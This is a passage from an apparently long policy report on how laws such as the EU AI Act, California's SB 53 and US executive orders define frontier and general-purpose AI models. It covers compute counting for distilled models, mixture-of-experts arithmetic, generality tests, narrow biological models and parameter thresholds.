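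The objection is much stronger when someone else owns the teacher model. Suppose a company trains the 30-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens from a closed model and 10 trillion written by people. If the company guesses that the closed model has 200 billion active parameters, the student's total is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. If the closed model actually has 500 billion, the total is 1.36 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The company could make this mistake in good faith, and the Commission would have trouble catching it.

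### Proposed repairs

Erben and colleagues would count both the compute that directly changes a model's parameters and the compute that produces training material tied to the model's current state. They would leave out ordinary synthetic text because a developer can reuse it for other models, although they acknowledge that this is in tension with the preamble to the AI Act. They would include the compute a teacher model uses to supply probabilities. Under their rules, the student in the worked example would count as 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the flagship generated its 20 trillion training tokens, and as 2.36 × 10^25 FLOP if the flagship supplied probabilities for them.

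That distinction is questionable because a company can store a teacher's probabilities for a fixed text and use them to train a second student, just as it can reuse text. The rule would also give developers a legal reason to choose one method of distillation over another. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of this kind rewards designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose.

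Their more promising idea for distillation is that a regulator could investigate any model that scores unusually well on benchmarks for the compute its developer reports, since benchmark scores roughly indicate how much compute a model took. A good distilled model would stand out on this test. The regulator could then ask about the model it was distilled from, and in the EU, the Commission could designate the distilled model if its capabilities justified it.

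Another option is to give the student the teacher's status, as New York's original clause was meant to do. This closes the gap without counting tokens, but unless the law adds another condition, it would also cover a tiny student that can do little more than sort email. Counting part of the teacher's training compute would be fairer in principle, but Erben and colleagues found no reliable way to work out how much of it ends up in the student.

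Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on risk-relevant capabilities rather than compute, and to update it regularly. A student model would then count if it was capable enough, however it was made. As with other capability tests, developers would know for certain whether a model counted only after training it.

Raising the European threshold would make many of these questions less important. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP in their summary, and Campos said in 2025 that chairs of the Code of Practice had publicly suggested the same figure. The flagship and its copies would be above that threshold, but neither version of the hypothetical student model would be. Regulators would have fewer small derived models to deal with, but would depend more on designation to catch the dangerous ones.

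### What this means for the five cases

Under these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 (case A) may not legally be a new model. If Anthropic made it by training Opus 5 further, it counts as the same model as Opus 5 in the EU, despite the new name and lower price. If Anthropic did a new large pre-training run, it counts as a different model.

The status of GPT-6 Sol and Luna (case B) depends on how OpenAI made them, which it hasn't explained in enough detail. If OpenAI cut Luna down from Astra, Astra's compute counts toward Luna's total, and Luna is almost certainly above both the European and the American lines. If OpenAI trained Luna from scratch on text that Astra wrote, Luna could be above the European line and below the American one. OpenAI's statement that it used similar methods for all three models fits either possibility.

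Fast mode and lower-precision copies (case C) are the easy ones, since they have the same status as the original in both places.

For Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B (case D) to reach the European threshold, a teacher model with 250 billion active parameters would have to generate about 20 trillion tokens for it. A large developer could conceivably do this, but nothing suggests that Alibaba did.

For GPT-4 (case E), the rules matter only for its later versions. In the EU, any version that OpenAI built on the original pre-training run counts as the same model, and its compute total includes the compute used for the original.

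## Whether generality or architecture decides

The Frontier Model Forum, the Seoul commitments and the EU all limit their definitions to general-purpose models, and California's law covers only foundation models. A model that does only one task falls outside all four definitions, regardless of how well it performs or how much compute its developer used.

None of the definitions requires a model to have a particular architecture, or internal design. A design chosen for speed can still affect a model's legal status because it changes how much compute training takes.

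### What counts as general-purpose

Under California's SB 53, a foundation model has to meet three conditions:

- its developer trained it on a broad data set
- its developer designed it for generality of output
- people can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks

The law doesn't specify how broad the data must be or how many tasks are enough. The EU's AI Act is similarly vague, requiring "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

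In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission therefore added an indicative test. It considers a model general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Speech counts as language, and computer code counts as text. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The draft guidelines had set a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, with no condition about output, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Even the current threshold is low. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be.

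The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that passes it is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission gives several examples, all trained with 10^24 FLOP:

| What the developer trained the model to do | Passes the indicative test? | General-purpose if it can do little else? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Yes, because it generates text | No |
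| Generate music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes, because it generates sung words | No |
| Play chess or video games | No | No |
| Model the weather | No | No |

Conversely, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. This exception could matter for very cheap models, such as one with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes only 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train but might be quite versatile if the data is good. Unlike the 10^25 threshold, this one counts only compute that directly updates the parameters, so it includes the compute used to train a student model on a larger teacher's text but not the compute used to generate that text.

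### A cheap model for coding

A model tuned for coding will usually still be general-purpose, because it generates text and its training compute will usually exceed 10^23 FLOP, which is not much for a commercial model. The exception for narrow models depends on what the model can do, not on what its developer sells it for. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A that predates the guidelines, a model can have significant generality even if its developer tuned it for one task or field.

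If a company trains a general model further on software, the result can probably still summarize a contract or answer a history question, perhaps less well than before, so it is still general-purpose. A small model trained from scratch only to suggest the next line of code as a programmer types is more like the speech transcriber. A model trained only on code that can also read bug reports, plan changes and write documentation is harder to classify, because neither California nor the Commission explains how different two programming tasks must be to count as distinct.

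Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose measuring generality directly. Their study, written for the Commission's research service, starts from 14 cognitive abilities and reduces them to four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualization, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

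A regulator would test a model in each domain, with human performance as a reference, and combine the results into one score. Burden and colleagues don't recommend a particular formula or passing score, but they consider several kinds of average. The choice matters a great deal for specialists. Here are two invented models, with scores between 0 and 1:

| | Scores in the four domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
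|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coding specialist that handles ordinary prose badly | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The arithmetic mean rates the specialist as more general than the generalist, which is absurd. The other two averages suit a test of generality better because they penalize a very weak domain.

A coding model that passed such a test would be eligible for the label, but it would still have to pass the definition's main test, whether of rank, danger or compute. The report's five test cases are all general-purpose language models, so generality doesn't distinguish between them.

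### Narrow models that may be dangerous

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also covered some narrow models. It set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The lower threshold applied even to purely biological models, which fell outside the order's main definition because that definition required broad training data and a wide range of uses.

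The lower threshold makes sense if a narrow model can be the most advanced and most dangerous in its field. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from a research center at Georgetown University, explains that biological design tools such as AlphaFold help researchers predict and engineer biological molecules. Someone could also use such tools to design new pathogens or toxins. Even a tool with no information about law or history could make a DNA sequence riskier while altering it just enough that it no longer matches the prohibited sequences screeners look for.

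It may not need much compute, either. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of sequence data takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, as in the earlier example, that costs about $167,000. A university laboratory could afford that, so a threshold this low would cover small organizations, which the higher thresholds spare, and a lot of harmless research.

The same biological model fails the EU's indicative test because it generates neither language nor images. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models as systemic-risk models, so it couldn't designate this one unless it turned out to be general-purpose despite failing the test. California's law would probably exclude it too, even if its developer used more than 10^26 operations.

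A separate rule may suit the danger from such models better than calling them "frontier models", as with Google's specialized cybersecurity model, but someone still has to write that rule. The order is no longer in force, and SB 53 has no lower threshold for biology. A later order, Executive Order 14409, focuses mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

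### Mixture-of-experts models

None of the definitions requires a particular architecture. The closest they come is mentioning self-supervision, a training method in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, and they don't strictly require it. The EU Act says "including where" a developer uses it, and Executive Order 14110 said that dual-use foundation models "generally" use it.

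Architecture matters because of the arithmetic. Take a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters in total, of which only 32 billion are active on any one token, and suppose that its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule gives two very different answers:

Active parameters only: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

All parameters: 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

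The first figure is below the European line of 10^25, and the second is nine times above it.

The lower figure follows from the Commission's guidelines, under which developers estimate the operations performed in training by multiplying the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. The annex also includes the 6 × N × D formula with the *total* number of parameters, but the Commission offers that version only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture of experts, the inactive parameters take part in no calculation for that token, so they add no operations. Erben and colleagues likewise recommend counting only the active parameters.

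Calculating from the hardware leads to the same answer. If the developer has 2,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that peak, the cluster performs 8 × 10^17 operations per second and finishes the training in about 42 days. If the training took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the same cluster would need more than three and a half years.

This model would reach the European threshold if its developer increased the training data to about 52 trillion tokens. It might reach it with fewer, because reinforcement learning and private synthetic data also count. The American laws count operations too, so the same reasoning should apply to their threshold of 10^26.

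A dense model with a trillion parameters, trained on the same text, would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU would presume that it posed systemic risk. The dense model might well be better, but probably not by as much as the 31-fold difference in compute suggests. Erben and colleagues say that sparse designs reduce the cost of training and running a model while maintaining its capabilities. If so, training compute understates the capabilities of sparse models relative to dense ones, and the Commission would have to rely on its power to designate the most capable sparse models as posing systemic risk.

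For Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, the cheap model in case D, the classification is probably the same whether active parameters or all parameters are counted. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure the Commission gives for two of its small reference models, the training compute would be 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP with active parameters and 7.6 × 10^24 with all of them. Both totals are above the threshold for general-purpose models and below the one for systemic risk.

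### Other designs built for speed

Some developers save computation by using extremely low precision. BitNet models, for example, replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the compute formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models, which would let a developer train one on about 38 times as much data before it reached a threshold. However, they get the 0.16 figure by comparing energy use, while the Commission's guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their precision, and California's law explicitly includes integer operations. A model's legal compute total would therefore fall much less than its electricity use.

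Most language models write one token after another, but a text-diffusion model starts with noise or blanks and refines a whole passage in several steps, so it can produce many tokens at once. Google DeepMind announced an experimental text-diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025 and reported a speed of 1,479 tokens per second, excluding a short delay at the start. In Google's tests, it almost matched the company's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on the HumanEval programming benchmark, scoring 89.6% against 90.2%. It scored much lower than Flash-Lite on the science questions in GPQA-diamond, with 40.4% against 56.5%.

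Gemini Diffusion's scores are therefore the only reason it was not a frontier model by relative capability. A diffusion model that matched the best models across a range of benchmarks would qualify.

Its training compute would also count in the usual way. If a developer trains a model on the same text many times, hiding different words each time, every pass adds to the total. For one of its reference models, the Commission counted 164 passes over 61 billion tokens as about 10 trillion tokens.

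### Counting parameters

Executive Order 14110 set a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters, which California and New York didn't adopt. The EU gives parameter counts a secondary role in designating systemic-risk models and in identifying general-purpose ones. The preamble to the AI Act treats a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data.

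Two of the Commission's reference models show why size alone is a poor guide:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP | No |
| Model C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |

Model C is less than a sixth the size of Model A but took about 1.7 times as much compute to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that many people consider training compute a better proxy than parameter count or data set size, partly because it tracks performance most closely. According to the paper, the other two still have some value as backups.

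A strict minimum size, though, would exempt small models with long training runs, even if they were as capable as the flagship models of a year earlier.
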